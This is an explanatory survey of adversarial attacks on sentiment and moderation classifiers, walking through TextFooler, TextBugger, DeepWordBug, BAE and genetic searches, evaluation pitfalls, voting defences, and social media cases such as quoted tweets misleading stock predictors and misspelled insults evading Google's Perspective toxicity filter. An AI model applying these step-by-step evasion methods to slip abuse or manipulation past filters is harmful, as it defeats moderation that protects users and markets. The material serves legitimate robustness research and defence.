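# Adversarial attacks on social media text and sentiment analysis, and defence by random changes to the input

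## How opinion classifiers work and what counts as an attack

Sentiment analysis automatically sorts texts by the opinion they express. A sentiment classifier labels a review, tweet or comment, usually as positive or negative. Brands use these classifiers on what customers write about them because there is too much for staff to read, and some traders use the sentiment of posts about a company in their forecasts. Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks*, list social media monitoring, customer support and customer feedback analysis among the popular uses. Moderators on social platforms depend on similar classifiers that separate abusive posts from acceptable ones.

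*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes users who alter toxic posts so that a platform's filter passes them as legitimate. An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that the model mislabels it while a human reader would still label it correctly. Random input defences change the incoming text at random at test time. Often the system makes several altered copies and returns the label that most of them receive. How well these defences appear to work depends a great deal on what counts as an attack and how researchers run the test.

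### From text to label

A classifier first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. A neural network then condenses the sequence of vectors into a single vector for the whole text, the embedding. From the embedding a last layer computes one raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function named softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

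$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Raw scores of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so the system returns "positive". It would return the same label if the positive probability were only 0.51. To change the label, an attacker therefore only needs to push the negative probability slightly above 0.5.

Much of the research concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers fine-tune the general model by training it further on labelled reviews. The version that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked in *Is BERT Really Robust?* has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Some current systems skip the fine-tuning. A decision model such as TypeSafe's Jev receives the text with an instruction and a list of options, and returns an option with a probability. An attacker interacts with both kinds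 of system in almost the same way, by submitting text and reading the result.

### The definition, and the trouble with distance

Write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to a text $x$. Jin and colleagues require two things of an adversarial example $x'$:

$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \geq \epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar two texts are and $\epsilon$ is the minimum similarity allowed. The second condition can also be written as an upper limit on the distance between the texts. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) express the definition as an optimisation problem, where the attacker looks for the smallest change $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ that makes the classifier assign the wrong class.

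This scheme comes from work on images, where it fits well. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text has no such small steps, so two different texts are never indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues pointed out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). In one of their examples, BERT correctly labels as negative a review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" turns the label positive, though any reader can see the extra letter.

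A common measure of how much an attack has changed a text is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. It reflects meaning poorly, since one edit turns "not funny" into "now funny" and reverses the opinion, while "film" and "movie" are five edits apart. Other researchers count the share of words changed, or compare the embeddings of the two texts by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine reflects meaning better, but a loose limit on it still allows many changes in meaning. Among the altered texts that Morris and colleagues collected, for example, a "surprisingly romantic ride" had become a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

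They proposed replacing the single distance with four kinds of constraint. Depending on the situation, an attack may have to preserve meaning, keep the grammar intact, stay within a set number of edits, or avoid looking tampered with. They then asked people whether the edits made by two well-known word-replacement attacks preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 means "agree". The averages were 3.28 and 2.70. When they tightened one attack's similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. I think a success rate is almost meaningless without the limits it was measured under.

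The definition also needs a check that the correct answer has stayed the same. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls this validity, meaning whether people still give the altered text its original label, and separates it from naturalness, meaning whether people suspect tampering. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, add that the model must have been right before the attack. After checking whether the correct answer had stayed the same, they kept only 5,586 of 7,802 altered inputs.

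Success rates for attacks on sentiment analysis can fall sharply when the altered sentences are checked for a change in sentiment. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, attacked Jev on 50 film-review sentences and changed the decision on 93.9% of those it had labelled correctly. They then had two other language models label the altered sentences without seeing the reference answer. When they counted only the attacks where both models gave that answer, the success rate fell to 73.5%. For AutoTrust, another decision model tested on the same altered sentences, it fell from 75.5% to 24.5%. The checking models may mislabel sentences that a person would label easily, so the lower figures probably miss some real successes.

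### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute directly which words the decision depends on. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and each text sent to the model is called a query. If the model returns scores, the attacker can see that replacing one word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.81, keep that replacement and try the next. If the model returns only labels, most single edits have no visible effect, and the attacker has to search without that guidance. Some authors add a grey-box attacker, who knows the training data and the general structure of the model.

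Hu and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker. In 465 sampled pairs of a question and an attack method, a single proposed edit flipped 13.1% of decisions, while a search that used the probabilities Jev returned to guide further edits flipped 43.2%.

The changes themselves fall into levels:

- At the character level the attacker misspells words or swaps in lookalike symbols. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, show "foolish" with a zero in place of an "o". A person corrects this without effort, while the tokeniser no longer finds the familiar word. Spell-checkers catch many such edits.
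- At the word level the attacker usually replaces words with near-synonyms. The choice is enormous: a sentence of 20 words with ten candidates for each has $11^{20}$ versions, about $7 \times 10^{20}$, so every practical attack needs a shortcut through them.
- At the sentence level the attacker paraphrases, or adds a sentence that should not affect the answer.

Many attacks mix levels. Current models may resist plain rewording better than the older ones did. In tests by Hu and colleagues, synonyms or paraphrases flipped at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. Lan and colleagues report 73.5% for the same version of Jev, partly because they count a sentence as lost if any one of several attacks succeeds, including character edits. The questions also differ. Hu and colleagues took 586 of their 862 reference answers from Jev's own stable responses, which probably favours questions on which the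 model's confidence was already high.

### Test sets and measures

Studies in this area use the same few labelled text datasets. Jin and colleagues give the sizes and average text lengths of four of them, and *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) gives the sizes for SST-2.

| Test set | Texts and labels | Training / test texts | Average length |
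|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 words |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 6,920 / 1,821 | One sentence |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 words |
| Yelp | Customer reviews; 1–2 stars negative, 4–5 positive | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 words |
| AG's News | News items in four topics | 120,000 / 7,600 | 43 words |

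SST-2 comes from a dataset with five levels of sentiment, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The two-class version merges the levels on each side and drops the neutral sentences, and Yelp also leaves out three-star reviews. Both therefore contain few lukewarm opinions, which are presumably the easiest for an attack to flip. None of the five datasets consists of social media posts.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a system labels correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker alters them. Jin and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 90.9% to 13.6% under their attack. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of average length, and sent the model 1,134 queries per review. On the short MR sentences, it needed 166 queries per sentence.

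Papers also report an attack success rate, but they use different denominators. If one counts only the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, the success rate on IMDB is $(90.9 - 13.6)/90.9$, or 85%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines its accuracy measure as 100 minus the success rate, which would give 15% here instead of 13.6%. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) divides by all the texts that the attacker attempted. The differences are small for a good classifier, but they can change the ranking of two defences with similar results.

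The number of queries causes more trouble because an attacker who may send fewer queries succeeds less often, so a low limit makes any defence look better. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that the field has no established protocol, and sets no limit in its own experiments. Hu and colleagues allow between 64 and 1,024 queries per question, depending on the method. A platform might well notice a thousand near-identical posts from one account, but that gives no protection if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model.

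### Static and targeted evaluation

Suppose a researcher attacks an undefended model, saves the altered texts and shows them to a defended model. This is a static evaluation. In a targeted evaluation the researcher runs the attack afresh against the defended system itself. (Many authors also speak of a "targeted attack" when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. With only two labels, that distinction disappears.)

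In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed how much the results of the two evaluations can differ. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and attacked it with TextFooler, a word-replacement attack. Then they fine-tuned new BERT models on the same data without any defence, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training.

| BERT on IMDB | Clean accuracy | Static evaluation | Targeted evaluation |
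|---|---|---|---|
| Model originally attacked | 97.34% | 3.48% | 3.48% |
| Retrained, first new seed | 96.72% | 76.64% | 1.64% |
| Retrained, second new seed | 97.13% | 76.23% | 2.46% |

Retraining the model with a new random seed thus raised accuracy by more than 70 percentage points in the static evaluation, but not at all in the targeted one. This is probably because the attack stops at the first wording that changes the label. The altered text then lies just across the boundary between the classes, and a retrained model's boundary is in a slightly different place. Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out which evaluation their papers had used.

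Sourati and colleagues made a static test harder by keeping only texts whose alterations had misled three different source models, which removes most successes due to accidents of a single training run. Static evaluation also corresponds to a real attacker who prepares a text elsewhere and cannot try it out before posting. But a good static score is weak evidence that a random input defence works, because random changes may rescue a text close to the border just by nudging it across, as a new seed does. Targeted evaluation is a harder test, and an adaptive attack, which attackers redesign to defeat a defence they know about, is harder still.

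### Why a vote over altered copies can help

Random changes damage ordinary text as well, and a single altered copy may easily receive the wrong label. Voting is meant to repair this. Suppose the system makes $n$ altered copies, with $n$ odd, and labels each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then correct with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

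If each copy independently has a probability $p = 0.7$ of being classified correctly, a majority vote is correct 78% of the time with three copies and about 98% with 25. The gain is large because the majority of 25 is wrong only if at least 13 votes are wrong, and the expected number of wrong votes is 7.5.

The same sum shows that voting lowers accuracy when $p$ is below a half. If an attack is strong enough that only 40% of the altered copies receive the right label, a vote over 25 of them is correct about 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

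The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the copies err independently. They all come from one text and pass through one model, so they tend to share errors. If all 25 votes are always right or wrong together, the majority is correct 70% of the time, the same as a single vote. Real systems fall somewhere between full correlation and independence. Suppose each copy is right with probability 0.9 on half of the texts and 0.5 on the other half. The average is still 70%, but voting raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the first half and leaves it at 50% on the second, for a total of 75%. The average accuracy of single copies therefore does not determine how much voting will help. That depends on how many of the attacked texts get the right label on more than half of their copies, and an attacker who can query the system will look for wordings that do not. Randomised smoothing also returns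 the most frequent label over many random copies, and it gives a mathematical guarantee for a limited number of edits.

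## How word-replacement attacks flip the label of a review

TextFooler, a word-replacement attack by Jin and colleagues, reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 13.6%. The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. TextFooler first finds the words that most affect the label, then replaces them one at a time. Most similar attacks follow the same steps but differ in how they rank the words or which replacements they use.

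### TextFooler on one short review

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A charming film with a clever script and a moving finale" as positive, with a probability of 0.96. The review and all scores in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the published algorithm.

The attacker deletes one word at a time, sends the shortened review to the classifier and notes the new probability. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ for the review without the word $w$. The importance of the word is the drop that its deletion causes:

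$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| clever | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| moving | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| script | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| finale | 0.95 | 0.01 |

If deleting a word alone changes the label, the algorithm also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two labels, this rise equals the drop in the original label's probability, so the score doubles. A word whose deletion took the probability from 0.96 to 0.40 would score 1.12 instead of 0.56, which puts it near the top of the list. The algorithm then removes words such as "a", "with" and "and" from the list, because replacing them would break the grammar.

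TextFooler starts with "charming" and finds up to 50 of the nearest words in a table of word vectors, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that some ordinary word vectors place "better" next to "worst" because the two words occur in similar sentences. TextFooler instead uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.

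The candidates then go through two filters. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. The second puts each candidate into the review and compares the sentence before and after, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. In this example, the similarity must be at least 0.84. Only candidates that pass both filters go to the classifier.

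| Candidate for "charming" | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| charm | 0.80 | Rejected as a noun | – |
| seductive | 0.71 | 0.79, rejected | – |
| delightful | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| cute | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| quaint | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

No candidate changes the label, so the algorithm keeps the one that lowers the probability most, "quaint", and moves on to "clever". Suppose that "smart" now brings the probability to 0.64, "crafty" to 0.47 and "cunning" to 0.41. Both "crafty" and "cunning" flip the label. When several candidates do so, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, here "crafty", even though "cunning" lowers the probability more. The result is "A quaint film with a crafty script and a moving finale", which the classifier classifies as negative. Most readers would still take it for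 praise, though slightly cooler than before.

The attack used 18 queries: one for the original, eleven for the deletions and six for the candidates that passed the filters. For a review of $n$ words in which the attacker tries to replace $m$, the attack needs at most $1 + n + 50m$ queries, far fewer than the number of possible rewordings. But the search is greedy, so it never goes back to "charming" to check whether "cute" would have combined better with some other replacement for "clever".

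Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the MR sentences correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The sentence filter weakens the attack far less than random word choice does. Without the filter, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the replacements fit the sentences less well. In a sentence about "expressive" computer-animated faces, the unfiltered attack replaced the adjective with "diction", whereas the full attack used "affective".

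### What the other attacks change

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library that builds attacks from four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, a transformation generates possible changes, a set of constraints rules some of them out, and a search method selects which to try next. The library includes 16 attacks from earlier papers, and a researcher can combine the search method from one with the constraints from another.

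DeepWordBug, presented in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), instead misspells the important words. It swaps two letters or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so that "Artist" becomes "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". Many classifiers of the time looked words up in a fixed dictionary and gave every unlisted word the same "unknown" vector, so one wrong letter could make "wonderful" indistinguishable from any other unlisted word. BERT, by contrast, breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, but this gives it little protection. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) reports an 82.3% success rate for DeepWordBug against BERT on MR.

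DeepWordBug also has its own ways of ranking words, one of which compares beginnings and endings of the text. To score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the attacker subtracts the classifier's score for "This is definitely my" from its score for "This is definitely my favorite". The attacker then subtracts the score for "restaurant" from the score for "favorite restaurant" to measure the word's effect on what follows. The final score is a weighted sum of the two differences.

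TextBugger, an attack by Li and colleagues, combines misspellings with synonyms. It tries five changes to each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a lookalike or one adjacent on the keyboard, and replacing the word with a near-synonym. It keeps the change that most lowers the probability of the correct label. On long reviews, it reduces the number of queries by scoring whole sentences first. It discards sentences that the classifier labels differently from the full review, then starts with the sentence that most strongly supports the review's label.

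PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, also replaces words with synonyms but chooses the order differently. The name stands for "probability weighted word saliency", where a word's saliency is the drop in probability when the attacker replaces it with an unknown word. A salient word may have no harmful synonym, but TextFooler still uses queries to test its synonyms. PWWS first looks for the most harmful synonym of every word, then ranks the words by the drop in probability this synonym causes, weighted by the word's saliency. If "charming" had only harmless synonyms, it would rank lower.

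BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT's own suggestions for replacement words to attack BERT. BERT was trained to guess hidden words from their context, so it can suggest words for a given position in a review. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym table may offer "broke" for "poor" but the context suggests "terrible". A word that fits the context can still have the wrong meaning. For example, in "the food was good" a language model may well suggest "bad" for "good", so BAE also needs a sentence filter. BERT-Attack works through the words in order of importance, as TextFooler does. According to Wang and colleagues, it differs only in taking its replacements from the language model.

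BAE can insert words as well as replace them, and the insertions did more to lower accuracy. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's test on MR, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%, while BAE with replacements alone lowered it only to 44.1%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT have little effect on a classifier built on BERT. When BAE followed a replacement with an insertion, accuracy fell to 19.2%. In one example, "This film offers many delights and surprises" became "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled the new version negative, although both added adjectives are words of praise.

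Some attacks use genetic search instead of the greedy procedure. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes the general method. The attacker keeps a population of differently altered texts and scores the fitness of each, for example by the probability of the wrong label. The fitter texts become parents. Each new text combines words from two parents (crossover) and is then changed at random (mutation). The new generation replaces the old one, and the process repeats until a text succeeds or the attacker reaches the limit on attempts. Genetic search can keep a pair of replacements that only work together, which a greedy search may never try.

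The best-known version comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat it on IMDB, with a success rate of 99.7% against 97.0% on an older type of network. But the two attacks had worked under different limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits and ran them against BERT on MR, the order reversed:

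| Search method | Success under TextFooler's limits | Queries per sentence | Success under strict limits | Queries per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search gained at most four percentage points over the greedy search and used more than 40 times as many queries. The greedy search is therefore the better choice for an attacker whose queries cost money or attract attention. TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser limits.

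A genetic search can also work without probabilities, so hiding them does not stop word-replacement attacks. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) uses only the predicted labels. It picks 30% of the positions in a text at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the label flips. This usually changes the text much more than necessary, so the attack then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text. The genetic search starts from the resulting text.

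### TextBugger against commercial services

In 2018 Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment services and models that they could only query, including products of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They presented the work at a security conference in 2019. The results describe the services as they were at the time of the tests, but they showed that the problem was not limited to models that researchers had trained for their own experiments.

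| Service | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Attack success, IMDB | Words changed, IMDB | Attack success, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 96.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 95.7% |

Amazon's service classified one review as negative with full confidence. After TextBugger, the attack by Li and colleagues, put lookalike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible" and a space into "weak", the service classified the review as positive with 89% confidence. DeepWordBug did considerably worse than TextBugger on the same four services, with success rates on IMDB between 34.5% and 68.1%. It chose its misspellings at random, while TextBugger tested several and kept the most harmful.

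An attacker could also prepare altered reviews without querying the services. Li and colleagues altered film reviews to fool their own models, then submitted them to five of the services. Between about 15% and 40% of these texts succeeded, depending on the model, the service and the dataset. These rates are far below those in the table, but the attacker does not have to send the services a series of near-identical reviews that could be traced.

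Correcting the altered IMDB reviews with a context-aware spell-checker substantially reduced the attack's success against the four services, to between 20.8% and 32.2%. This was a static evaluation, because the attacker had not taken the spell-checker into account. The spell-checker repaired fewer than 10% of the synonym replacements, so an attacker who expected it could use more of those. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the bugs in the next version.

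### Whether the altered texts still mean the same

Wang and colleagues show how different attacks altered a favourable review that told readers they did not need to know about music to appreciate the film. All three altered versions received the label "negative".

| Version | The film's qualities as described |
|---|---|
| Original | "easygoing blend of comedy and romance" |
| DeepWordBug | "easygoing blsend of comedy and romance" |
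| TextFooler | "easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad" |
| BERT-Attack | "its straight hybrid of satire and - defaulted" |

The misspelt version keeps everything a reader needs. TextFooler's version changes the meaning of the review, and the last version has little meaning left. A classifier that assigns a label to "satire and - defaulted" with low confidence is not clearly making a mistake.

Jin and colleagues asked people to label and compare the original and altered versions of 100 MR sentences. The two versions got the same label in 92% of cases, and the pairs averaged 0.91 on a scale where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object to the similarity question because two sentences that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. When they asked about meaning instead, both TextFooler and the genetic attack got much lower ratings. A grammar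 checker also found new errors in half of TextFooler's texts. People shown a mixture of real and altered MR sentences told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The lists of candidate words cause part of the trouble. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for an attack that also considers context, but notes that some of the words the attack proposes are not synonyms. The way TextFooler applies its sentence filter may also contribute. The printed algorithm compares each new version with the current altered text, while the accompanying description says the comparison is with the original. If the program follows the printed algorithm, several small shifts in meaning can each pass the filter and add up to a large one.

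Morris and colleagues set strict limits to match human judgement, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. In the worked example above, only "delightful" would pass, and it hardly changed the score. Under these limits, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. When the researchers removed the new limits one at a time, success on MR rose to 52.9% without the word limit, 28.7% without the sentence limit and only 11.6% without the grammar checker. TextFooler's high success rate thus depended mainly on replacements that were not close synonyms, and very little on bad grammar.

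Wang and colleagues tried a different constraint, an anomaly detector. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish ordinary texts from texts that four attacks had altered, and used its output as a "degree of anomaly" between 0 and 1. An altered text now had to mislead the classifier and also score below 0.5 on the detector. The success rates against BERT fell sharply:

| Attack | MR, without detector | MR, with detector | IMDB, without detector | IMDB, with detector |
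|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 82.3% | 8.9% | 74.5% | 28.6% |
| TextFooler | 80.4% | 39.8% | 86.6% | 41.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7% | 15.4% | 87.4% | 18.2% |

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on MR with RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two successors of BERT, and saw similar drops. TextFooler's success rate fell from 67.2% to 36.9% on RoBERTa and from 63.6% to 34.6% on ELECTRA. They conclude that such models are more robust than the papers on attacks had claimed.

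TextFooler still kept about half of its successes on MR, with a success rate of 39.8%. The detector recognised 82% of TextFooler's finished texts on that dataset, and discarding those would have left a success rate of about 15%. The measured rate was probably higher because the attack kept searching when the detector rejected a wording, and often found another that passed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same calculation for BERT-Attack predicts about 21%, which is higher than the measured 15.4%.

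The detector also probably doesn't measure what people mean by a natural text. It learned to recognise the output of particular attacks, including the three in the table. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attack changed "any better" to "any best" in a statement that a director could not have done any better. The detector gave the altered text a degree of anomaly of 97.6%, although readers can still understand the sentence and a hurried reviewer might well make the same slip.

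### Texts that only need to be understood

An attacker may not care whether the text looks natural. Someone who wants a hostile review to pass as a friendly one needs customers to understand it and the classifier to mislabel it, and online reviews are full of misspellings anyway. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document, who know that someone has altered it but do not mind as long as they can read it. People who post abuse may not care about looking natural either. Goyal and colleagues recall that extra full stops and spaces between words were once enough to lower the toxicity scores of Google's Perspective service.

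The evidence on misspellings supports this reply. Li and colleagues showed 297 people original and altered versions of film reviews and online comments. The participants gave the intended label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed only 30.1% of the inserted changes, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. However, too many misspellings can make a text unreadable, and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, warns that they may change its meaning irreversibly.

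Word replacement is a harder case, because a reader can repair "blsend" but cannot recover "romance" from "ballad". Even so, a sentiment label is much coarser than a meaning. A review can lose its details and remain plainly favourable. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three people to label original and altered texts from three datasets:

| Texts shown | Correct sentiment labels | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
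|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.3–95.7% | 4.26–4.35 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 79.1–83.1% | 3.17–3.41 |
| Altered by BAE, replacements only | 84.3–85.2% | 3.89–3.91 |

Averaged over the datasets, people labelled TextFooler's texts correctly about one eighth less often than the originals. Reducing the 86.6% that Morris and colleagues measured on MR before they tightened the limits by one eighth gives about 76%. This is only a rough estimate because the experiments differ, but it is far above the 10.6% that they found with strict limits. Those limits probably exclude many texts whose meaning has changed but whose sentiment has not. The higher figure therefore seems closer to the truth about whether a sentiment classifier can be misled, while the lower one is a better guide to whether BERT gives different labels to sentences with the same meaning.

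Unnatural wording can still hurt an attack, because the platform can look for it. According to *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a grammar checker easily catches texts with grammatical errors. Many altered texts contain such errors, but a filter that rejected every review with one would also reject many honest customers' reviews. Wang and colleagues' detector is more selective. In their test with TextFooler's texts on MR, its published precision and recall imply about 21 false alarms among 500 ordinary sentences. Such a detector would stop most misspelt reviews, which people read easily, but let through more of TextFooler's replacements, which people sometimes cannot understand.

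## Attacks on posts in social networks

Film reviews are convenient for experiments, but platforms run text classifiers on posts for many other purposes. Alsmadi and colleagues group the research into six applications, which are sentiment analysis and the detection of rumours, satire, hate speech, misinformation, and clickbait and spam. The journal version of their survey, *Adversarial NLP for Social Network Applications* (2023), uses the same six categories.

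Researchers have studied the six unevenly. Alsmadi and colleagues found very little work on attacks against rumour detectors. The study they discuss under satire has no attacker, since its researchers used adversarial training only to make a detector rely less on who had published a text. Alsmadi and colleagues also report that an attack on TrollHunter, which detects malicious tweets with 98.5% accuracy, succeeded 40% of the time, and that MALCOM, an attack on fake-news detectors, succeeded 94% of the time.

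### How posts differ from film reviews

Posts are short: tweets averaged 20 words in the Twitter datasets that Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) used in *All You Need is "Love"*, compared with 215 for an IMDB review. The attacker has fewer words to change, but the search also takes fewer queries. TextFooler needs about 20 queries to rank the words of a tweet and more than 200 for a film review.

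Platforms limit how often people can post. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, estimate the limit at roughly 10 to 100 posts a day, since the platforms do not publish it. An attacker whose post disappears also learns only that it failed, not how close it came to passing.

Slang and misspellings make posts harder to classify even without an attacker. One hate-speech classifier that Gröndahl and colleagues tested labelled 89% of offensive but not hateful tweets as not hateful, while the other four classifiers in that test managed at most 40%. It scored higher because its vocabulary was small. On average, it lacked more than 40% of the words in these tweets, and it associated unknown words with harmless posts. An attacker could exploit the same flaw by misspelling the hateful words.

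Sentiment classifiers also make many mistakes on tweets. *Adversarial Machine Learning on Social Network* (2021) reports a model with 82.0% accuracy on tweets about airlines, whereas BERT exceeds 90% on IMDB. The model was an older type than BERT, which probably explains part of the gap.

On a social network, an attacker can also add text around a post, which requires no control over the post itself. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes an attack that changes a classifier's output for a text by placing a comment below it.

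### Quoted tweets that mislead a stock predictor

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three models that predict whether a share price will rise or fall the next day. The models combine tweets about the company with past prices:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = f(c_{t-h}, \ldots, c_t;\; p_{t-h}, \ldots, p_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the collection of tweets from day $t$, $p_t$ is the price data, and $h$ is the number of past days the model uses. The attacker cannot change the prices or other people's tweets, but can add a tweet to $c_t$. In this attack, the new tweet quotes a genuine one with a single word replaced. Because it mentions the right company, it is likely to pass the filter that collects relevant tweets.

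The attacker has to choose a tweet, a word in it and a replacement from a list of similar words. Testing every combination would take too long, so Xie and colleagues represent each option by a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no choice. They use the model's weights to compute how a small change in each number would affect the prediction error. They then adjust the numbers to increase the error and select the options with the highest values. This white-box attack requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only post tweets could not carry it out in this form.

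The data covered 88 companies from 2014 to 2016, with 1,408 test cases. The table shows the share of correct predictions that one quoted tweet reversed. The joint search adjusts all three choices at once, while the alternating search adjusts them one at a time.

| Model | Random choices | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
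| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are far below those for attacks on film reviews, largely because the genuine tweets remain in the input. The attack on Stocknet worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original than when it was added alongside it. Altering more tweets or more words helped only a little.

Xie and colleagues also tried deleting a word from the quoted tweet instead of replacing it. Random deletions reversed 11.9% of FinLSTM's correct predictions, and deletions chosen by the two searches reversed 12.1% and 11.6%. The choice of word may therefore matter little for FinLSTM, with most of the effect probably coming from repeating a tweet.

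Even a modest attack success rate can make a stock predictor useless, because the best models are right only about 60% of the time. Reversing 16.8% of the correct predictions would reduce 60% accuracy to about 50%, no better than chance. In a simulation with Stocknet, an investor who started with $10,000 had about $3,200 less after two years with the attack than without it.

Xie and colleagues attacked only predictions that turned out to be correct, but an attacker cannot know on the day which ones those are. If the attacker also reversed 16.8% of the wrong predictions, accuracy would fall only to about 57%. If the simulation made the same selection, the simulated loss is therefore probably too high. Some replacements would also look odd to a human trader. In one quoted tweet, "Top Buy Stocks" became "Top unsettled Stocks", which no longer recommends buying.

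### Lowering a toxicity score

Someone who wants to post abuse usually controls the whole text and only needs to get it past a filter. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tried to evade Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They took nine phrases from the service's demonstration page that scored between 79% and 91%. After they misspelled the insults or put punctuation or spaces inside them, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

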